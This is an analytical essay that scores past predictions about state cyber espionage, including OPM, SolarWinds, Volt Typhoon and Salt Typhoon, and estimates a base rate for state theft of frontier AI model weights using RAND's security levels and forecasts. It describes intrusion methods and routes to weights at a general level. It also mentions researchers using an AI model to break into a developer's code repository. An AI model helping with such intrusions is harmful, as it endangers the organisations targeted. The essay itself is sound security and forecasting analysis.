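The delays are minimums, because investigators can only date the earliest activity they have found, and they often find earlier activity later. Microsoft at first thought Volt Typhoon had been active since mid-2021, a date Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* still gives, which would make the delay about two years. In February 2024 US agencies reported that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years, which more than doubled the delay. The head of SolarWinds later said the intruders might have been in the company's network since January 2019, which would lengthen the delay in that case from 15 months to 23.

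The growth figures are less reliable. For SolarWinds, the number of federal agencies rose from two to nine, but the number of affected organisations can appear to have fallen. In December 2020 the company said up to 18,000 customers might have installed the infected update. By February 2021 the White House said the Russians had gone on to exploit nine agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1 percent of 18,000. Anyone who treated every installation as successful espionage would have greatly overestimated the campaign.

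How much Salt Typhoon appears to have grown also depends on what is counted. In December 2024 the White House said that the group had breached at least eight American telecoms companies, and by August 2025 the FBI cited 200 American organisations. That is 25 times as many, but the FBI was no longer counting only telecoms companies. The number of countries affected gives a fairer comparison. That number may rise further, since Norway's security service reported intrusions there in early 2026, according to ITPro's *Security expert warns Salt Typhoon is becoming 'more dangerous'*.

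The latest figure for Volt Typhoon comes from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the lab has notified hundreds of victims since it identified the group's current method of hiding its traffic. The hackers route each break-in through a chain of hijacked devices, which they can build in under two minutes and usually abandon within hours. The lab's lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned that his team's observations were not "a complete census". Lumen sells network security, so it benefits from attention to the threat, but it had little reason to tell hundreds of organisations about intrusions it could not document.

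Discovery and publication can be years apart. Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, writes that the lab had tracked these intrusions for three years before publishing its report in October 2026. During that time, anyone who tried to count Volt Typhoon's break-ins would have got far too low a number, unless they belonged to the small group of researchers, officials and victims who knew about them.

These four intrusions are among the most famous partly because they turned out to be larger than people first thought. Breaches that investigators quickly found to be minor attract less attention, so estimates of a typical intrusion's size probably grow less than they did in these cases.

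For scoring predictions, the delays matter more than the growth. Suppose a sceptic had said in January 2020 that no foreign spy agency would get into several federal agencies by the end of November. On 1 December a scorer would have marked the prediction correct. Two weeks later the scorer would have had to mark it wrong, because earlier intrusions had become public. Scorers should therefore treat a finding of no espionage as provisional for several years, and even four years would have been too short for some of Volt Typhoon's victims.

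### Claims that the intruders were under control

The clearest failures came from people who said that a particular danger had been dealt with. In March 2014 OPM learned of an intruder in its network. That July its director, Katherine Archuleta, told a Washington television station that there had been no breach, that no information had been lost, and that she was confident the agency could protect its data. Her confidence was in effect a prediction that played down the risk of espionage, and it was already wrong when she expressed it. A second intruder had been inside since May, and investigators later found that background files were being copied that summer.

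OPM's own auditors judged the danger better. In November 2014 they reported that 11 of the agency's computer systems were operating without a valid security authorisation, and they recommended that the director consider shutting such systems down. They deserve only limited credit for this, because federal auditors find serious weaknesses at many agencies every year and so will be right whenever something goes wrong. Their warning was still more useful than a general one because it named the systems and proposed a remedy.

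#### The understanding between Obama and Xi

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. Some observers came to regard the agreement as a rare success for cyber diplomacy. In June 2016 FireEye reported a steep fall in the successful Chinese intrusions it was seeing.

FireEye did measure a fall, but the understanding may not have caused it, since the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two leaders met. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking that May, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. FireEye also considered that Chinese hackers might have become fewer but more skilled. If so, part of the measured decline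 came from defenders detecting a smaller share of intrusions.

The reduction did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later US prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a campaign that had stolen data from more than 45 technology companies. A prediction that commercial theft would stay low was therefore correct through the end of 2016 but wrong by the end of 2018. Calling the improvement durable implied that it would last at least until then, so that deflationary prediction failed. People who reported only that intrusions had fallen were right.

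None of the intrusions in the table helps settle this, because the understanding covered only theft for commercial gain. It left governments free to spy on each other's officials and break into each other's infrastructure. OPM and Salt Typhoon therefore don't show that China broke its promise, although many people might reasonably have expected more improvement than the wording required.

#### Monitoring and forward defence

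American officials had also invested in defences that were supposed to stop operations like SolarWinds. EINSTEIN, a federal monitoring system, checked traffic to and from civilian agencies for signs of known attacks. In 2018 the Pentagon also adopted a strategy of "defending forward", or disrupting hostile hackers in foreign networks before they reached the United States. Neither detected the Russian campaign, and the hackers had been inside federal networks for months when FireEye discovered it.

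Failed predictions are harder to find here than failed defences. A strategy sets out goals, and the Pentagon did not estimate its chances of meeting them. On election day in November 2020 General Paul Nakasone, who led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, said he was very confident in the measures his organisations had taken against foreign interference. Taken literally, he was right, because he was talking about the election and no foreign hackers are known to have altered votes. His confidence sounds complacent in hindsight because Russian spies were reading federal emails at the time.

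Outsiders had good reason to doubt EINSTEIN. In January 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the system against 489 known flaws in common software and found that it could recognise attacks on 29 of them, or 6 percent. Because EINSTEIN looked for known attacks, it was likely to miss a new one hidden in a legitimate update. Anyone who assumed before December 2020 that the system was keeping skilled intruders out had ignored a public warning, though it is difficult to name an official who made that claim in a form that can be scored.

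#### Pre-positioning as an inflated threat

The hardest claim to score is about "logic bombs", malicious code left in a system to do damage when triggered. In a policy brief based on his article, Lindsay discussed inflated threats and mentioned a member of Congress's assertion that China had "laced the U.S. infrastructure with logic bombs". Lindsay was plainly sceptical, and the public evidence for the assertion was weak in 2015.

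Taken literally, his scepticism still holds up, because Volt Typhoon mostly uses stolen passwords and tools already on its victims' computers, and nobody has published evidence of logic bombs across American infrastructure. Scored by apparent intent, it does not. The politician's main point was that China was positioning itself to sabotage essential services, and American agencies now say the same. Chris Butera of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in October 2026 that hackers linked to Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure "with the aim of disrupting critical functions", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*.

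Such intrusions had begun before Lindsay wrote. In July 2021 US agencies disclosed that Chinese state hackers had targeted 23 American gas pipeline operators between 2011 and 2013 and had got into at least 13 of them. The agencies concluded that the hackers meant to put the pipelines at risk. Something close to what people feared had therefore already happened when sceptics were calling the fears inflated, and the government took eight years to publish its full assessment.

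Officials cannot reasonably blame the sceptics for ignoring evidence that officials had withheld. Zetter notes that even with Volt Typhoon, officials and researchers spent years describing the group in extreme terms while publishing little supporting evidence. Brito and Watkins had objected to this practice. However, the sceptics should have given less weight to the lack of public evidence. A government that finds spies in its pipelines may keep quiet to avoid revealing how it found them, so its silence is weak evidence that there are none.

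The purpose of Volt Typhoon's access is still partly inferred, but the evidence for it has improved. The group's victims include water, rail and energy companies, which hold few secrets a foreign government would want for their own sake. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say that Energy Department facilities have also been affected. Black Lotus Labs found that the break-ins repeatedly concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas, states with major bases and supply networks that the American military would need in a war over Taiwan. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. China publicly denies any involvement.

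Horka thinks the hackers are combining pre-positioning with espionage, because his team also saw them copy documents about military operations. A scorer can count Volt Typhoon against someone who dismissed pre-positioning, but shouldn't assume that all of its hundreds of victims were targets for sabotage.

The list of failed predictions that played down intrusions is therefore fairly short. It includes Archuleta's assurance and the belief that the 2015 understanding had a lasting effect. Lindsay's doubts about pre-positioning belong on it only if the scorer goes by intent. The best-known sceptical theories, those of Rid and Gartzke, are not among the failures.

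### How far the sceptics' replies hold up

Sceptics can answer that espionage is not an attack, and the American government has mostly not treated it as one. In June 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said you had to "salute" the Chinese for what they had done at OPM. *US Congress email breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign* (Singh, 2026) reports that ten years later the US Treasury planned to punish Chinese intelligence bodies for Salt Typhoon, but dropped the plan in order to protect a truce between Trump and Xi.

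But an intrusion can do serious harm without being an act of war. Lucas Kello, a scholar of international relations, made this objection to the sceptics before most of the intrusions in the table had come to light. *Correspondence: A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange between Kello and Lindsay, quotes Kello as arguing that a framework built on Clausewitz "misses the essence of the cyber danger", because the new weapons make more kinds of harm possible between war and peace. His objection has some force against Gartzke, who gave espionage only a few lines in the opening pages of his article, but less against Rid, who said that non-violent confrontation was the real challenge. In both cases Kello was criticising what the sceptics chose to study, which does not show that their predictions were false.

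The sceptics' second reply, that having access is not the same as causing an effect, applies mainly to Volt Typhoon. In his Belfer Center policy brief, *Making Sense of Cyberwar*, Gartzke asks whether attackers can turn virtual harm into tangible benefits. So far Volt Typhoon has caused no publicly known blackout or water shortage. If it tried to, Ukraine's experience suggests that it might manage a burst of disruption in the first week and then struggle to repeat it. The reported conversation in Geneva also illustrates Gartzke's dilemma about threats. If the Chinese officials were hinting at what they could do, they were talking about access that the Americans already knew of and were trying to remove.

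This reply may be right, but nobody can confirm it in peacetime. A week of confusion at ports and bases in Hawaii might matter a great deal if China were invading Taiwan that week, whereas Ukraine had years of fighting in which to recover from Russia's opening attacks. Volt Typhoon has shown that the alarmists were right about access, but without a war we may never learn whether they are also right about its consequences.

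The strength of Lindsay's argument that stolen data is hard to use depends on what the thief takes, and it is strongest for industrial designs. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons are so complex that a country can steal a great deal of information about them and still be unable to build equivalents. However, a company's ability to use stolen designs grows with its own expertise. Lindsay was describing China in 2015, and Chinese manufacturers have since become much stronger in many advanced industries, so his argument is probably somewhat weaker now, even for industrial designs.

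Lindsay's argument was never as strong for other kinds of information. A recorded phone call is useful to anyone who understands the language and knows who is speaking, and a stolen password works as soon as the thief types it in. A personnel file takes some analysis, but a government can do that with clerks and a database, without an aircraft industry. Three of the four intrusions in the table collected largely this kind of material, and the fourth, Volt Typhoon, collected passwords as well as military documents. The argument therefore has little bearing on the value of what the intruders took.

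Stolen information can also do harm before anyone uses it. The Washington Post reported that after the OPM breach, the CIA withdrew several officers from the American embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The stolen files listed State Department employees, so Chinese analysts could have compared them with the names of the embassy's staff and looked more closely at anyone missing from the files. The CIA had to act without knowing whether China had done this.

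## From a tally of failures to a usable base rate

Alarmists have mostly been wrong about disruption, while people who played threats down made their clearest mistakes about espionage. The table below combines the verdicts on both groups' predictions. Similar warnings share one entry, so all the warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor count once.

| | Disruption | Espionage | Pre-positioning |
|---|---|---|---|
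| Alarmist and right | Many attacks on Ukraine, starting with the invasion | OPM's auditors on its weak systems; Alperovitch on spying in Ukraine | "Logic bombs", scored by intent |
| Alarmist and wrong | Cyber Pearl Harbor; the Pew majority; the Forum's "very likely" answers; mass outages in Ukraine in 2022; spillover from Ukraine | None scored | "Logic bombs", scored literally |
| Deflationary and right | Smith; the Pew minority; Maschmeyer and Kostyuk on military effect | The 2015 Obama-Xi understanding, judged at the end of 2016 | Lindsay's doubts, scored literally |
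| Deflationary and wrong | None scored | Archuleta's assurance; the 2015 understanding, judged at the end of 2018 | Lindsay's doubts, scored by intent |

The table has seven failures, leaving aside pre-positioning, which has only one dispute, with a verdict that depends on the scoring method. All five alarmist failures concern disruption, and both deflationary ones concern espionage. If two of the seven were picked at random to be the deflationary ones, the chance of picking exactly the two espionage failures would be 1 in 21. Counting the two entries about the war in Ukraine as one raises the chance to 1 in 15.

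That would be fairly good evidence if the cases were a random sample, but they are partly a collection of famous ones, and hardly anyone remembers an official who warned of spying that never took place. The lack of false alarms about espionage may therefore only mean that nobody has looked for them.

The same pattern would appear if neither camp had any skill. No catastrophic cyberattack has happened, so anyone who ruled one out was right, and states spy so often that almost anyone who predicted more spying was right too. One person who always expected the worst and another who never did would produce much the same table. The table is therefore better evidence of how often these events happen than of whom to believe.

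### Why the share of failed warnings is the wrong number

Every warning of a cyber Pearl Harbor whose deadline has passed has failed. Using that 100% failure rate as the probability that the next warning will fail would imply that the event is impossible, which nobody believes. Adding warnings that came true to the tally would make the rate more plausible without making it more meaningful.

Nobody has a full list of warnings, so the share that failed depends on which ones the compiler found. Repeated warnings inflate that share, and successful warnings tend to be forgotten because people write about the event instead of who predicted it. The OPM auditors' report, for example, is much less famous than Panetta's speech.

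Even a complete list of failed predictions would only measure how well forecasters did. Estimating the chance of weight theft requires a base rate, the number of thefts divided by the number of opportunities. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, Valeriano and Maness (2018) criticized "hyperbolic perspectives based on limited observations" and argued for counting incidents instead.

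### All state cyber operations

The dataset they helped build is the most careful attempt to do so. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes the dataset's second version, which contains 433 incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61 percent of them, simple disruption 28 percent, and more serious damage to systems 10.7 percent. The researchers also rated severity on a ten-point scale, where ten means the incident directly caused mass deaths. A few incidents were rated five or six, and none were rated higher.

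These figures support the pattern in the table without relying on famous predictions. Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* that most other catalogues are curated lists, whereas theirs applies one set of coding rules throughout. Their dataset still depends on public reports, which probably miss more espionage than disruption. If so, the true share of espionage is above 61 percent.

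Other collections give very different totals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* lists 76 state-sponsored operations for 2019 alone, most of them espionage. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* lists just 44 state campaigns against American organisations from 2012 to 2024, because it includes only those the US government formally attributed. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024), from a European research project, has 2,889 incidents between 2000 and May 2024, but it also includes attackers that are not states.

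The Council on Foreign Relations warns that its tracker over-reports incidents in English-speaking countries and may have missed some incidents. As an example of how an entry can change, it cites the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde. Investigators first blamed a terrorist group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate, and it emerged only months later that French intelligence suspected Russia, so a count of state operations made that spring would have left the attack out.

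For weight theft, a bigger problem is that these collections have no denominator, because they count the organisations that states attacked but not the ones that states left alone. The 433 incidents average about 21 a year, which makes it practically certain that some state will spy on a rival next year, but a company can't use that rate to work out its own chances of being attacked.

### Insider theft of trade secrets

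A state can also recruit an employee. Employees already have permission to enter the building and log in, so good defences against hackers may not help much. In January 2026, a former Google employee was convicted of taking AI secrets for China, which shows that insider theft happens at companies developing frontier models.

But many trade-secret cases involve people who take files to a new job or start a competing business, with no government behind them. Court records also contain only the thefts that a company noticed and a prosecutor pursued. Opportunities for theft are hard to count too, because a company with 100,000 employees has many more potential thieves than one with 1,000, but most of them can't access the weights. Insider cases are more useful as a reminder that any rate based on hacking alone is too low, because a state that fails to steal the weights by hacking can try using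 an insider.

### Thefts of code and keys from technology companies

Among the classes of incident with enough cases to count, the closest to AI model theft is state theft of source code or secret keys from leading technology companies. Source code is the text of a program as its engineers write it, and the keys are secret numbers that a company's systems use to check who is logging in. The victims are large and technically skilled, and they can't get a secret back once somebody has copied it. Six such thefts are well known.

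In Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in January 2010, hackers from China broke into Google and many other companies. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System*, they took the source code of Gaia, the system that controlled access to nearly all of Google's web services. The claim about Gaia comes from a single unnamed source who spoke to the New York Times, but Google confirmed that it had lost intellectual property.

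In 2011 intruders at the security company RSA copied the "seeds" for its SecurID tokens, small devices that tens of millions of people used to generate login codes.

Microsoft accounts for three of the six. The Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds breach searched Microsoft's source code in late 2020. Microsoft (2021) said they downloaded code for small parts of three products (Azure, Intune and Exchange) and, judging by their search terms, appeared to be looking for passwords and similar secrets.

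A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did more damage with a single stolen key, which it used in 2023 to forge login tokens and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board found in its official US inquiry, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

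The third Microsoft case shows why early counts are often too low. In January 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that Russian hackers had read some of its executives' email and that there was no evidence they had reached any source code. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had since got into some of its source code repositories.

The last of the six is F5, a Seattle company whose equipment manages traffic on corporate and government networks. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported that F5 discovered a breach by state hackers on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it on 15 October. The hackers had taken part of the source code of F5's main product and details of flaws that the company was still working on.

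### A worked example

The four companies are on the list only because they were robbed, so dividing the six thefts by four would overstate the rate of theft. A fair calculation needs a list of companies that was chosen by a rule unrelated to break-ins and includes those that lost nothing.

One such rule is to choose companies by their size at the start of the period. Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Oracle and Qualcomm were among the largest American technology companies in early 2009. Following these ten from 2009 to 2025 gives 10 × 17 = 170 firm-years, where a firm-year is one company observed for one year. (Hewlett-Packard split in two in 2015 and counts as one company throughout.) The rule doesn't depend on which companies were later robbed, although anyone making the list today already knows which ones were.

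Here, the event occurs when a state's hackers gain access to source code or secret keys that the company meant to keep private. Access alone counts, because anyone who can open a file can usually copy it.

The count excludes distillation, which would otherwise dominate it. Chinese distillation campaigns have targeted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since late 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Including them would add four victims in about two years, and the calculation would then predict more distillation with near certainty but wouldn't estimate the risk of weight theft.

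RSA and F5 are not on the roster, so their cases drop out. The one theft from Google and the three from Microsoft remain:

rate = 4 ÷ 170 = 0.0235 per firm-year, or about one theft every 42 firm-years.

A thorough search of all ten companies' disclosures might find more thefts. Even if four is the right count, it is small enough that chance could have made it much higher or lower. The usual plus-or-minus formula works badly for a count this small, and can produce rates below zero for even smaller ones, so the exact Poisson interval is more suitable. Its lower end is the expected number of thefts at which four or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is the expected number at which four or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. For a count of four, the interval runs from 1.09 to 10.24. Dividing by 170 gives a rate between 0.006 and 0.060, so the upper end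 is more than nine times the lower.

To turn the rate into a probability for several companies over several years, we can use

P(at least one theft) = 1 − exp(−rate × firms × years).

The product in the brackets is the expected number of thefts. If thefts occur independently and at a steady rate, exp of minus that number is the chance of no theft, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one. For five AI developers over five years, the expected number is 0.0235 × 5 × 5 = 0.59, and the chance of at least one theft is 44 percent, with an interval of 15 to 78 percent.

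This is the chance of a publicly known theft of code or keys, assuming that AI developers suffer such thefts as often as the ten companies did. It is not yet an estimate of the chance that model weights will be stolen.

### How the answer moves

Other reasonable, or at least tempting, choices change the answer a great deal.

| Version of the calculation | Thefts | Firm-years | Chance for five companies over five years |
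|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies chosen by size | 4 | 170 | 44% |
| The same ten, plus the Google insider | 5 | 170 | 52% |
| The same ten without Microsoft | 1 | 153 | 15% |
| Only the four companies known for being robbed | 6 | 68 | 89% |
| A hundred technology companies, with no further thefts | 6 | 1,700 | 8% |
| The ten, if half of all thefts are undiscovered | 8 | 170 | 69% |
| The ten, if each campaign robs two companies | 4, in 2 campaigns | 170 | 25% |

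Choosing the roster after the fact doubles the estimate, from 44 to 89 percent. A roster of a hundred companies would make the estimate too low, because it would include uneventful years at many companies that have little a foreign government wants. A frontier AI developer is a more attractive target than the average technology company, so 8 percent is probably too low.

The result also depends heavily on Microsoft, whose record is directly relevant to at least one developer. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that it shared the weights of its unreleased models with one outside company, Microsoft. Someone could still argue for leaving Microsoft out. It is an unusual target because so many governments keep their email on its servers, and the Cyber Safety Review Board called its security culture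 inadequate.

#### Undiscovered thefts

The assumption that half of all thefts stay hidden is only an illustration, since undetected thefts can't be counted. EuRepoC says that its data leave out "a potentially great number" of cases that victims did not detect or disclose. The misuse of the stolen Microsoft key could easily have gone undetected too. Microsoft didn't notice it, and the State Department caught it with an alarm that its own staff had written. The alarm relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence.

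The thieves also had to use the key on Microsoft's servers, which gave others a chance to detect them. Someone who steals a model can run it on their own hardware without contacting the developer again. The share of thefts that go undiscovered may therefore be larger for model weights than for keys.

Whether to make this adjustment depends on what the base rate is for. A company setting its security budget should care about all thefts, including those it would never hear of, while someone scoring a forecast can use only the known ones.

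#### Campaigns with several victims

The formula treats thefts as independent events, but spies often attack many companies at once. Aurora affected more than 34 organisations, according to CNCF's *Operation Aurora*. If each campaign against AI developers stole from two of them on average, the expected number of thefts would still be 0.59, but the expected number of campaigns would be half that, so the chance of at least one theft would fall to 25 percent, though any theft that did occur would probably not be the only one.

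The past thefts were not independent either. Google's investigators linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora and to the RSA theft, and a single Russian service was behind the other two Microsoft cases. Two groups may therefore account for five of the six thefts, including all four on the roster. So the true uncertainty range is wider than 15 to 78 percent, and the future rate also depends on the decisions of a handful of organisations in Beijing and Moscow, which could change their priorities within a year.

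### From source code to weights

A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, while a signing key is a short string of characters and a program's source code may fit on a memory stick. The weights' size makes their theft easier to notice and less likely to succeed.

The thief also needs nearly all of the weights, whereas even part of a program's source code can be very useful. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that the stolen portions gave the hackers "a technical advantage" in attacking F5's customers. Microsoft said that the intruders of 2020 never reached the complete code of any product. A similarly incomplete set of weights from an AI company might be worth very little.

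This difference matters most because it changes the count. Of the four thefts on the roster, only the theft of the signing key was certainly complete. The theft of Gaia's code was also complete if the newspaper's source was right. One complete theft in 170 firm-years gives a 14 percent chance that at least one of five developers would suffer a complete theft over five years, and two give a 25 percent chance.

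The number of copies can make model weights either harder or easier to steal than source code. Software engineers usually keep copies of the code they work on, so source code ends up on many laptops, while a developer can keep the weights on guarded servers. However, every group of machines that answers customers' questions needs its own copy of the weights, and a popular model may run in many data centres. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary of RAND's work by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists additional unmonitored copies among the ways attackers could get to the weights.

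Keeping a single copy does not guarantee its safety either. RSA stored its seeds on one well-protected server, the "seed warehouse", and the hackers still got them, according to an article reposted by HITB. A reader's comment under Schneier's *The Story of the 2011 RSA Hack* (2021) quotes the explanation that RSA needed to use the seeds, so one server on its internet-connected network had a link to the warehouse through a firewall. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale, since they earn money from a model only while it is running.

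Fewer people need permission to copy weights than to read source code, which should also lower the risk, because each person with access is another possible way in. In 2021 Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network through one engineer, whose device it had probably compromised before Microsoft bought his employer. But a small group is easier to single out. The Aurora hackers tried to find out which engineers worked on the login code, and a spy service could do the same with the people who look after a model.

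Most of the six thefts also differed from weight theft in purpose, because they were a means of reaching somebody else's data. The seeds helped attackers impersonate RSA's customers, the signing key opened other people's mailboxes, and the flaws in F5's product could let an attacker into networks that used it. Weights are valuable mainly in themselves. RAND describes them as the product of a developer's entire investment in data, algorithms and computing. A government that wants a better AI model may therefore try harder to steal them than the record suggests, but a spy service that mostly wants access to other people's secrets may not try.

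Before considering any evidence about AI companies themselves, a reasonable starting estimate is a roughly 25 percent chance that hackers working for a state will steal a complete model from at least one of five developers within five years. That is about 1.2 percent per company per year. The estimate is based on only two complete thefts, so the interval runs from 3 to 65 percent. The true figure would be higher if many thefts stay hidden or if states want weights more than they wanted code, and lower if the size of the files stops most attempts.

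## What the warnings of weight theft predict, and what has happened so far

The cases behind the 25 percent estimate all come from other kinds of technology company. AI developers have a short history, but people have warned since at least 2023 that a foreign state could steal their secrets. Few of these warnings included a date or a probability. Some described how weak the defences were and others how much harm a theft would do, but neither is a prediction that a theft will happen. By late November 2026, no confirmed case of a state copying a frontier model's weights had become public.

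### RAND's five levels of security

Many warnings about weight theft draw on RAND's 2024 report, which lists 38 ways an attacker could access a model's weights. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their money, time and skill, and defines a matching security level for each. A company at level 3, for example, could probably stop a criminal syndicate but not an intelligence agency. The figures below come from Dean's (2025) summary in *Security Forecast*.

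| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget of one attack | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | An individual or small group, several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | About 10 people, several months |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by state hackers | Up to $10 million | About 100 people, a year |
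| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | About 1,000 people, several years |

The difference between levels 4 and 5 depends partly on how much a state wants the model. In a February 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, said level 4 might be enough for a company that was number 400 on China's list of priorities. He thought it realistic to expect the leading AI companies to be much higher on the list, and he guessed that most of them were then between levels 2 and 3.

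RAND's report describes a vulnerability. It implies that a capable state would probably succeed if it tried to steal weights from a company at security level 2 or 3. It doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to try, or by when, so we can't judge the report right or wrong by whether a theft happens. People who cite its 38 attack routes as evidence that a theft is coming are adding their own prediction.

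The budgets in the table may also be out of date. The three Hacktron researchers who got into OpenAI's code repository in July 2026 used an Anthropic model and spent less than $3,000 on AI usage. By budget alone, this was a level 2 attack, although the figure leaves out the value of their time and skill. If AI lets a few people do work that used to take a large team, a company will need better defences just to stay at the same level.

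### Warnings without a date

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. Reuters describes the memo as a warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, though the title suggests that China was already benefiting from OpenAI's work. The warning Reuters describes can't be scored because it is only about what could happen, like Toffler's claim that terrorists could shut down the banks.

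In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that he published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner predicted that on their current course American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. The prediction concerns know-how rather than weights. Its deadline has passed, but it can't be scored because he didn't say how to judge which breakthroughs are "key".

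Ladish made a bolder claim in his talk. He said that unless something changed, states would be able to steal model weights, and added, "In fact, I expect it has already happened." His deadline was therefore the day he spoke. He also said that most state intrusions are never detected, citing leaked National Security Agency (NSA) records that show many targets never made public. If he is right, we would see much the same evidence whether or not China had stolen a model by 2024. His claim could still be confirmed if somebody uncovers an early theft, but it can't be proved false. Anyone who includes it in a tally should list it as open and not wait for it to resolve.

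On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He warned that China could wipe out America's lead in AI with one click by stealing an advanced model's weights, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, reports that he also asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach their weights.

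Khanna warns about the consequences of model theft, so his warning could be correct even if nobody ever steals a model. His request for data may be more useful than the warning to someone scoring predictions. If the companies answer fully, they would supply the number of failed attempts, which is missing from almost every collection of cyber incidents. That number is needed to calculate how often attempts succeed.

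### The AI 2027 forecast

The most specific prediction of weight theft comes from AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop, published in April 2025. Its security supplement, written by Dean, describes China stealing the most advanced American model in early 2027 from OpenBrain, his name for whichever American developer is in the lead. Dean expects the US government to find out within a month and then help the company improve its defences.

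Dean based his forecast on RAND's security levels. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company could work with the weights in late 2024, which made insiders hard to guard against and kept such companies at level 2. He expected them to reach level 3 during 2026, mainly by restricting how much data could leave their data centres, but stopping a top-priority Chinese operation would require level 5. He thought getting from level 3 to level 5 after the theft would take about a year, even with the government treating it as urgent and AI doing much of the work. Ladish used a longer estimate from RAND's interim report, that the research needed for level 5 might take five years.

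He also drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops. One question was whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dean reports a "strong consensus", which he takes as a sign that current security is far from adequate. People who attend AI security workshops have probably thought about the problem more than most, but they are also likely to have already considered it serious. Their answers call for the same caution as those of the volunteers who answered Pew's question about cyberattacks.

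Dean's forecast is specific enough to check, because it names the thief, the type of victim and the approximate date, but it gives no probability. Dean says that many of his predictions are highly uncertain, and a scenario has to pick one date even if its author thinks several are plausible. As with Clarke's fifteen-minute attack, it would be fairest to record a verdict only on the assumption that Dean meant to forecast something probable. If "early 2027" means before May, the prediction is still open.

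The forecast that the government will find out within a month is harder to accept. The four intrusions by Russia and China examined earlier stayed hidden for between 11 months and more than four years. A theft in March 2027 would come to light in February 2028 if it took as long to discover as the one at the Office of Personnel Management, and in June 2028 if it took as long as SolarWinds. Weights are large enough that someone might notice a copy leaving, so discovery within a month is possible. But the government could also find out and say nothing, as it did for years about the intrusions at gas pipelines. A scorer who sees no announcement by May 2027 should therefore mark the forecast provisionally wrong and check again later.

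Dean also forecast how many insiders would be working for China. Based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project, he assumed that 0.5 percent of the employees with access to a leading American company's secrets were compromised in 2024, rising to 1 percent in 2026. He expected about 2,000 people to have such access by then, which implies that around 20 people at one company would be leaking its secrets. Public records can't confirm or rule out that number because they cover only people whom prosecutors have charged.

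### What the forecasting sites ask

Two forecasting websites have hosted questions about weight theft that can be scored. On Manifold, people bet play money on whether Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes someone stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. Only attacks after the market opened count. In May 2026, the market had 36 traders and its price implied a 41 percent chance.

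The market price is less informative than it seems, because a single modest bet can move it by almost four percentage points. One automated trader bet 78 units of play money on "no" and moved the implied chance from 43.3 to 39.6 percent. That trader put the chance at 18 percent. Another, which bet when the market stood at about 54 percent, put it at 25 percent. A forecast of 41 percent will get a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.17 if no company has disclosed a theft by the end of the year, and 0.35 if one has. A forecast of 18 percent will get 0.03 or 0.67.

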